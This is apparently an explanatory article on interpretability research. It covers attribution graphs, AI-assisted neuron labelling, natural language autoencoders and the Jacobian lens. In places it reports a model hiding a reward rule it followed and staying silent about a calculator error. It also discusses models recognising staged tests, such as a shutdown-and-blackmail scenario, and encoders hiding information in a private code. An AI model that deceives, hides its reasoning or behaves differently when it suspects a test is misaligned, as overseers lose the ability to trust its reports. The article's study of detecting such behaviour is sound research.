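Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They add that this share is difficult to quantify precisely, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, put the share at about 35 per cent and attribute that figure to Anthropic's work. The quarter is the better figure to use because it comes from the researchers who drew the graphs. It is still their own judgement about prompts they chose, and nobody knows what the share would be for a random sample of what people ask Haiku.

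Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the small model. They compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then made the same changes to the original and the corrected copy. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

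Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but the effects matched slightly less well in direction and worse in size. A team with more computing power could therefore copy the activations more accurately without copying the mechanism more faithfully.

Some of the agreement in the published examples is also automatic. When the researchers change a feature, they hold everything up to a chosen layer at preset values, so effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. They usually try several layers and use the one with the strongest effect. Lindsey and colleagues consider the best evidence to be changes in the model's final output, so the output "Sacramento" is more convincing than the accompanying changes in other features.

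### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention heads' shares are fixed, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to the position it came from. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out how the second "Aunt" was matched with the first, a step that defines an induction head and that earlier methods could explain.

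Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945, and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features by hand that mark correct answers, but they could only guess how the attention heads use them. The circuit found by hand in Chinchilla at least described the queries and keys at this step.

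Inactive features do not appear either, although their inactivity can determine the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are off. The researchers found this only by comparing prompts about him with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", which requires some idea of what to look for.

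The error terms contain whatever the transcoder fails to capture, and they have no interpretation and no inputs of their own. One prompt disguised a request for malicious code with misspellings and random capitals, and almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. An inspector would most want an explanation for unusual inputs like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

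Each graph also explains just one token of one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the three graphs looked much alike after the researchers grouped the features. Of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. In another test, twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" had no "say 'during'" feature in common.

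In principle, researchers could avoid working prompt by prompt by reading the weights between features, some of which are the same for every input. But with millions of features, many of these weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues could make sense of most connections only when they looked at just the 2,931 features in the small model that are active on two-digit sums.

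### Later repairs

Other groups can now use the method on open models. Anthropic has released a library for drawing the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that also process images. It uses single-layer transcoders and again includes error terms.

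Most progress has been in automating the manual work. *ADAG* sorts the nodes of a graph into 64 groups and automatically describes what activates each group and what it contributes to the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variants of a prompt, such as one with a different city, to help identify the concept each feature represents. It uses a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B. It still keeps attention fixed.

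*Tracing attention computation through feature interactions* follows up on the attention problem. Ameisen and colleagues had already outlined one approach, which attributes an attention score to pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. The number of pairs grows quickly, and with 235 active features at each position, a single score has about 55,000 possible pairs.

Cross-layer transcoders are still disputed. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a variant that can use more active features in some layers than in others. It cites a LessWrong post arguing that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for learning unfaithful circuits. The Copenhagen example raises the same concern, because the transcoder reaches the right result but possibly in fewer steps than the model takes.

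### When the behaviour runs over many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, taking a series of actions on a website or in a program. Each action can be dozens of tokens long and depend on everything the agent has done before. If an agent takes ten actions of 30 tokens each, a complete account would need 300 attribution graphs, one per token, each with its own error terms and fixed attention.

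In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) examined one such failure with probes, patching and sparse autoencoders rather than attribution graphs. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step the model received a list of possible actions, but 32.6 per cent of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. On a used-car dealer's site, for instance, it tried to type into a nonexistent search box instead of clicking the "Shop" link.

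A probe could often predict these failures before the agent wrote its first token. It scored a randomly chosen invalid action as more likely to be invalid than a randomly chosen valid one 80 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations along the direction found by a similar probe corrected 85 per cent of the invalid actions but made 7 per cent of the valid ones invalid.

The researchers had much less success finding the components responsible. Their best intervention strengthened all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the neurons in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9 per cent of the invalid actions and made 2.4 per cent of the valid ones invalid. If these rates held for the whole data set, steering would correct about 570 of 675 invalid actions, and the intervention on components about 60. Amplifying the neurons of a single layer could make a valid action invalid, but it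 produced meaningless text, not the plausible but non-existent search boxes that the agent produced on its own.

Patching also ran into difficulties. It showed that the list of actions influences the agent's choice, but not which property of the list causes its errors. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could copy it from its history, so disturbing the list made little difference. Patching also needs two runs that differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the correct action from the list, but this led to an invalid action in only 38 per cent of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after one step. Finding the "Mary" and "John" circuit depended on sentences that differed only in their names, and an agent on a live website doesn't provide such closely matched pairs.

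Even the successful probe detected something narrower than "this action does not exist". When the researchers changed the list of actions from the JSON data format to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. A ready-made sparse autoencoder did not help either, because the features that best separated valid from invalid actions made unrelated words more likely. The researchers could predict and largely correct the failure, but they could not explain it. This is only one failure in one fairly small model, and an autoencoder trained on agents' activity might do better.

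### Size, cost, coverage and remainder

Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the transcoder for it has 30 million features, each of which can write to every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues write that training such a transcoder takes significant cost and effort before any tracing can begin. People then have to read each graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows even after pruning. They write that this also takes "considerable time and effort", because no automatic method they tried could do all the grouping of nodes.

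Anthropic's researchers judged the graph satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the 18-layer model, the replacement without error terms predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. For Haiku, the transcoder leaves 21.7 per cent of the neurons' output unreconstructed, by the researchers' normalised measure.

The graphs do not explain the other three quarters of the prompts, why attention heads attend where they do, most inactive features, or anything in the error terms. Each graph holds only for the prompt that produced it, so together they do not describe Haiku in general.

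## Labelling every neuron with the help of AI

Attribution graphs trace the features of a transcoder, which stands in for a model's neurons, because the neurons themselves had seemed too muddled to label. But the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku fails to reconstruct about a fifth of the neurons' output. Labelling the neurons directly would avoid this error, though a large model has more than a million of them, too many for people to study one by one.

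Researchers have therefore tried using AI systems to do this. In 2023, a project at OpenAI produced good explanations for fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, estimated that about 70 per cent of the same model's neurons have one main meaning, and reported a higher share for a newer model. Better tools probably account for some of the increase, but he also defined success differently.

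### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each neuron and then score it.

First, GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, class notes *Automated Interpretability*). One example, from the technology site The Decoder, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Next, GPT-4 uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means the explanation does not help at all. The square of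 the score is the share of the variance that the explanation accounts for.

Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to "diy" and to "do it yourself", and GPT-4 explains it as "the letters iy".

| Token | Real activation | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| diy | 10 | 10 |
| shelves | 0 | 0 |
| built | 0 | 0 |
| yourself (after "do it") | 10 | 0 |
| with | 0 | 0 |
| pine | 0 | 0 |

The guess is right for five of the six tokens, but the correlation is only 0.63, so the guess explains 40 per cent of the variance. An explanation can fail by missing a single meaning if the neuron responds to that meaning as strongly as to the one GPT-4 found.

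According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, more than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a looser standard and counts 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, for which the explanation captured over half of the variance.

The share was low partly because GPT-4's explanations were imperfect. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that more capable models wrote better ones than weaker models. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. The low share also depended on the network being explained. The method worked less well for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain, and training a model with a different activation function improved the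 scores. Some neurons may also do something too complicated to describe in one short sentence.

A high score does not prove that a label is right either. If a neuron responds only to "don't stop" but is labelled "stop", the label is too broad, and its score depends on the passages used. In a six-token text where "stop" appears only after "don't", the guesses can match the neuron's activity perfectly and score 1. If one of the other tokens is a "stop" without "don't" before it, the score falls to 0.63.

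*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that mention the concept in GPT-4's explanation, and only on those texts. It also tested whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations given with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. So OpenAI may have understood fewer than 1.7 per cent of the neurons, even if more than that can be understood.

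OpenAI's explanations also described only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active on full stops might lead the model to capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show which effect the neuron has.

### Pointed faces and pool tables

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers misread the classic evidence for muddled neurons. The main example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues had considered whether every neuron might turn out to represent one clear concept if studied seriously, and answered, "Alas, this is not the case."

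Cammarata now says the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to the faces of foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

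The pool table and the dobermann are the most useful examples. A neuron for cats and cars has no reason to respond to a pool table, and a neuron for animal faces should respond to a dobermann. The V shape explains both, though it is less clear how it explains cat legs.

HeadTopics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying it detects only V shapes. Researchers could distinguish between these claims by showing the network plain drawings of a V, or photographs of cars with the front rounded off. The curve detectors in the same network passed seven kinds of test, including one in which researchers rebuilt them by hand.

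Another risk is that people can find a common factor in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown* explains Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which come from Italy. The example is meant to show that a strange mixture can have a simple explanation, but an imaginative reader could probably find another link between the same items. A label like "made in Italy" is convincing only if it also predicts how the neuron responds to things nobody considered when choosing the label, such as Italian and French cheeses.

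Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the essay's other examples in *I Can See Everything*, a post on his newsletter thezvi. In InceptionV1, Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons that each detect one pose, whether the object is a car, a dog or something else. When he gets stuck on a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

One neuron in a leading language model responded mostly to the letters "pr", but also to some Bengali text and some web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. These seemed unrelated until translating the Bengali and decoding the addresses showed that both were related to "pr". A person working through thousands of neurons might well have missed this, but current AI systems can easily read Base64 and Bengali. Some neurons that seemed in 2023 to respond to a mixture of unrelated things may therefore have been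 responding to just one.

### Related branches or unrelated meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and then comes to detect related ones. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Superposition instead predicts that a neuron combines features that rarely occur together, whether or not they have anything in common. Cammarata helped to propose both ideas and now thinks that recursive generalization was "basically right". He thinks neurons also seem polysemantic because of poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly because of their design or training data. In his view, the label "polysemantic" often reflects the observer's understanding more than the neuron itself.

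Researchers could test the two ideas against each other with snapshots from training. If recursive generalization is right, the neuron should start responding to "diy" before "do it yourself", and each new branch should resemble an older one. Under superposition, there is no reason to expect any such order.

However, the last meaning in a chain of related meanings can be far from the first. Someone who knows the neuron's history can see why it responds to "do it yourself", but someone who knows only the label "iy" will still predict its activations wrongly, just as they would if the second meaning were unrelated. With recursive generalization, an investigator knows roughly where to look for the branches but still has to find them.

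Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. This supports Cammarata's practical advice to study the network's own parts. But Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still found in *NeuronScope* that some neurons have several distinct meanings. Their system uses several AI agents to sort a neuron's activations into groups, explain each group, and revise the explanations after comparing them with the activations. The revised explanations matched the activations considerably better than explanations written in a single pass, which suggests that a single short label is often incomplete.

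Even if every neuron had one meaning, superposition could still occur in the residual stream. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT looked for it in the output layers of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, as The Decoder reports in *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. These layers hold a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The lists overlapped, and the overlap shrank in proportion to the length of the lists, as the researchers' theory of superposition predicted.

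Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Cammarata audited, must have overlaps too. Its vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, but its residual stream has only 5,120 numbers per position, so at most 5,120 directions can all be at right angles to each other. Its 1.6 million neurons all write to those same 5,120 numbers, so although Cammarata may be right that the neurons are clean, the signals that pass between them still overlap.

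### What counts as one main job

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B counts the poles of neurons, meaning the positive and negative ends of their activity. In GPT-2, activations are often slightly negative but never lower than about −0.17, so the positive end is the only one that matters much. Qwen3-32B has a different kind of neuron, which computes two weighted sums, g and u, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

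activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If g is 3, then SiLU(g) is 2.86. When u is 2, the activation is 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. When u is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. Positive and negative activations can therefore occur on different texts and have opposite effects.

According to the published configuration, Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, which makes 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 poles. If Cammarata's estimates hold for the whole model, they correspond to these numbers:

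| Verdict | Share of poles | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% | 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% | 66,000 to 131,000 |

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look better. A neuron that responds to bargains at one pole and to socks at the other would have two meanings, but it counts here as two poles with one meaning each. If 90 per cent of poles have one meaning, independently of each other, only 81 per cent of neurons have one meaning at each pole.

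The "one main job" category is also flexible. A pole qualifies if its activity centres on one concept, even if it has small offshoots and its weak activations do something else. HeadTopics notes that the percentages depend on thresholds. Suppose 75 per cent of a pole's strong activations are about bargains, 15 per cent about second-hand shops and 10 per cent about Finnish verbs. The pole would pass at a threshold of 70 per cent, but at 80 per cent an auditor would have to decide whether second-hand shops belong with bargains.

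Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines too loosely what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, in IBTimes UK, quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Weak activations are a particular problem for a loose definition because they can affect the output. In *Linear explanations for individual neurons*, researchers switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured the effect on its performance. The inputs with the highest activations accounted for only part of a neuron's effect, and the researchers had to include a large fraction of all inputs to explain most of it. A label that fits only a pole's strongest activations could therefore miss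 much of what the pole does.

Cammarata answers in part that people draw the boundaries between meanings in the wrong place. He thinks two or three meanings share a neuron because the network handles them in a similar way, so he would treat them as one group. He has also come to think of neurons as control flow. In this view, a neuron matters for which signals it lets through to other parts of the network, and asking how many meanings it has is almost the wrong question.

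This view is reasonable, but it makes the 90 per cent figure less important. If a neuron's job is what it does to other neurons, a list of texts that activate it is not enough to show that anyone understands it. Researchers would also have to change the neuron and check that the effects on the rest of the network fit the label.

### From 1.7 to 70 per cent

The two results for GPT-2 XL concern the same neurons, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the result for Qwen3-32B. Using current AI tools, Cammarata estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7 per cent.

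But the two percentages measure different things. In 2023, a neuron passed if a short explanation from GPT-4 predicted more than half of the variance in its activations. In 2026, it passed if it had one main meaning. The "diy" neuron in the table fails the first test with a score of 0.63, but it could easily pass the second as a neuron mainly for home improvement, with a minor second meaning. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is an important contribution, also points out that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable.

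Scoring the new labels with the old test would show how much of the increase comes from better explanations. If the new labels predicted half the variance for, say, 40 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, that would be an impressive improvement over 2023, though still well below 70 per cent.

Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A technical companion paper is to describe the language model experiments in detail. *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (Exame, 2026) notes that Cammarata's essay presents a working hypothesis and separates what he observed from what he expects.

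Some readers still got carried away. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it might go down as "a major moment in scientific history". Interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who had worked on the 2023 project, were much less enthusiastic, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. The essay makes a good case that many neurons are easier to label than most people thought, but it provides much less evidence about how well those labels predict what a model will do.

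### Millions of parts, a trillion pairs

Labelling all the poles of Qwen3-32B is affordable. The table compares this with describing how neurons work together. It assumes that each label or description costs 10 cents and has 15 words, and that a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. It counts only combinations of neurons in different layers, because neurons in the same layer can't pass signals to each other at the same position.

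| What needs a description | Number | Cost | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pole | 3.3 million | $330,000 | 20 months |
| Every pair of neurons in different layers | 1.3 trillion | $130 billion | 660,000 years |
| Every group of three in different layers | 700 quadrillion | $70 quadrillion | 350 billion years |

A person could read a complete set of labels in under two years, compared with about 1,000 years for the model's parameters. But each label describes a single neuron, and in some cases neurons matter only in combination.

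Hindustan Times reports an example of this from Nanda. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks each look harmless, but together they might be part of a plan to take over the world. Suppose a later neuron adds 0.6 for each of these two neurons that is active, subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero. It gives 0 if only one is active and 0.2 if both are. Someone who tested the two neurons one at a time would conclude that neither affects the later neuron.

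Cammarata could reply that the third neuron has a label too, so an inspector who reads all the labels would find "pointed objects and socks" and could look into it. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which every answer limits what the others can be, and argues that understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. He also thinks that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

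The reply works if a combination has its own neuron. It works less well if a behaviour consists of many small contributions that add up in the residual stream, each minor compared with what else its neuron does. The two rival explanations of the small networks that combine reorderings had a similar gap, since neither showed how the neurons work together.

However, nobody would need to describe all 1.3 trillion pairs, because many neurons are never active together and many connections are close to zero. It is hard to know which pairs to skip, but if one in 100,000 matters, describing those 13 million would cost $1.3 million at the same price.

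The strength of the direct connection between two neurons is easy to calculate by multiplying the list that the earlier neuron writes with the lists that the later one reads. Doing this for every pair in Qwen3-32B takes about 27 quadrillion operations, which a single modern AI chip could in theory finish in half a minute. But a strong connection has no effect if the two neurons are never active on the same text. The earlier neuron can also influence the later one through the layers between them, including the attention heads, even when their direct connection is weak.

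Experiments on the running model would pick up such indirect effects, but the number of experiments grows quickly when neurons are tested in combination. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records how a model with 442,368 neurons answered "Who are you?" when each neuron's activation was raised and then lowered, one neuron at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Testing every pair of neurons, with all four combinations of up and down, would require 391 billion replies. If the first experiment took a day, the second would take about 1,200 years. It would also cover only one question, and a different question might reveal different effects.

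Neuron labels also do not cover the 4,096 attention heads in Qwen3-32B. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that the neurons are already fairly sparse and tractable, but predicts that researchers will need different tools for attention and for the residual stream.

### Size, cost, coverage and remainder

Cammarata spent many months studying neurons before he published. OpenAI called its procedure "quite compute intensive" but did not give a price. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, while Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion, about 25 billion of which belong to its neurons. At 10 cents per label, labelling every pole of every neuron in Qwen3-32B would cost about $330,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

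GPT-4's explanations predicted more than half of the variance in activations for 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons. By Cammarata's later, looser standard, about 70 per cent of a sample of neurons from the same model have one main meaning. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones.

The work left on Qwen3-32B covers between 66,000 and 131,000 poles that nobody understands yet, the offshoots and weak activations of the other poles, all the attention heads, and most of what the neurons do together. Even the small share of poles without a label could affect many explanations. If a behaviour depends on 50 poles, and the unlabelled ones are spread evenly, the chance that all 50 have a label is between 13 and 36 per cent.

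## Translating internal states into words to find hidden goals

Even with a label for every neuron, a researcher would have to combine thousands of labels to work out what a model is representing at one moment. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that skip this step. Natural language autoencoders turn the residual stream at one position into a few short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens turns it into a ranked list of words. Neither method shows how the model arrived at its internal state. But safety testers often want to know something narrower, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, and a readable description of that state may be enough to tell them.

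### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with three copies of one language model. The first, the model under study, stays unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives the whole list of numbers that the first produces at one position in one layer, and writes a description of it in under 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list.

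If h is the original list and ĥ the rebuilt one, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce this error. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to a small error. It is given no correct descriptions to learn from, because nobody knows what the activation means.

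An ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so both copies need initial training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

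They score the result by the share of variance that the rebuilt activations explain. Suppose the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones miss by 0.15. The score is then

1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70

Preparation alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could get a high score without meaningful text by developing a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries information. In early runs without the preparation, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. To check for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words.

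### Testing the descriptions on Claude

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that it planned the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the same line break also mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this affected the rhyme, the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Opus's residual stream. Opus switched to the new rhyme in about half the attempts.

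Replacing the residual stream at the line break with the activation rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme. The plan for the rhyme may be stored mainly at another layer or spread across several positions.

In another test, Opus's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the difference in the same way, and Opus gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the mouse test, because the edit did not contain the new answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of Opus.

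The descriptions also helped researchers solve a problem in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Opus replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anyone with access to the data can confirm that these examples exist without trusting the descriptions.

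A third case shows how easy it is to read too much into a description. Researchers gave Opus a calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the answer itself and not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the rest of their account, in which Opus worked out 491 before it called the calculator and then relied mostly on its own result.

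### Invented details

Descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text. One description of the rabbit couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

General themes in the descriptions are more often correct than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes. More training does not seem to reduce false claims, since their rate stayed roughly flat while the reconstructions improved.

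An invented detail can help the reconstructor. In a description of a passage about a Korean dynasty, the name of the wrong king from that dynasty still points towards the right region of activation space. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing a true one increased the reconstruction error most on average, but removing a false claim on a related subject increased it more than removing an unrelated one. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the description is accurate.

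Readers can check the verbalizer's claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects a test. The verbalizer is also a complete language model that can draw its own conclusions. If an activation contains traces of a shutdown, an affair and an email account, the verbalizer might infer that the scene looks staged even if the model under study did not make that inference.

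### Reading words from the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. The method doesn't need a second language model.

A small change to the stream at one layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at the same position and at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and a table called the Jacobian holds the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over positions and over 1,000 texts:

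J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the stream at the chosen layer and h_final is the stream after the last layer. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this last step directly to the middle layers. It works well near the end of the model but less well earlier, where the same concept has a different direction.

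The averaging separates a concept from its use in any one text. Suppose a push in some direction changes the scores for two words as follows.

| Text | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about how many legs a web-spinner has | +3.0 | +4.5 |
| A children's story | +2.0 | 0 |
| A film review | +1.0 | 0 |
| Average | +2.0 | +1.5 |

From the question alone, one would label the direction "eight", but the average shows that "spider" is the better label.

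Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Typically only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of them J-space. The J-space part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

### A small part with a large effect

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, Sonnet answered "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the substituted concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5.

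This might have worked equally well with any representation of a spider. To check, the researchers derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, split it into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What they swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | about 10–15% | 61% |
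| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The small part therefore had most of the effect, and the rest worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. Coverage figures based on variance can mislead, because an explanation could account for 85 per cent of an activation's variance and still miss the part the answer depends on.

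Many abilities don't depend on the J-space. When Sonnet was given a Spanish passage and asked to name a famous author in the same language, it answered Gabriel García Márquez. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it answered Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Sonnet wrote fluent Spanish despite the same replacement. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests or on classifying emotions in text. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when Sonnet could write out its steps.

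The lens also works better for some concepts than for others. In one test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and checked whether Sonnet's answers changed to match. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses.

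Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved version from October. Some positions in a text produce very noisy Jacobians, which distort the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. They report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

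Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in people. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result doesn't settle the question.

### Unspoken suspicion of tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in staged situations where it could do harm. In one, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that the person who plans to shut it down is having an affair. If the model recognises the scene as a test, its refusal to blackmail that person is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real company.

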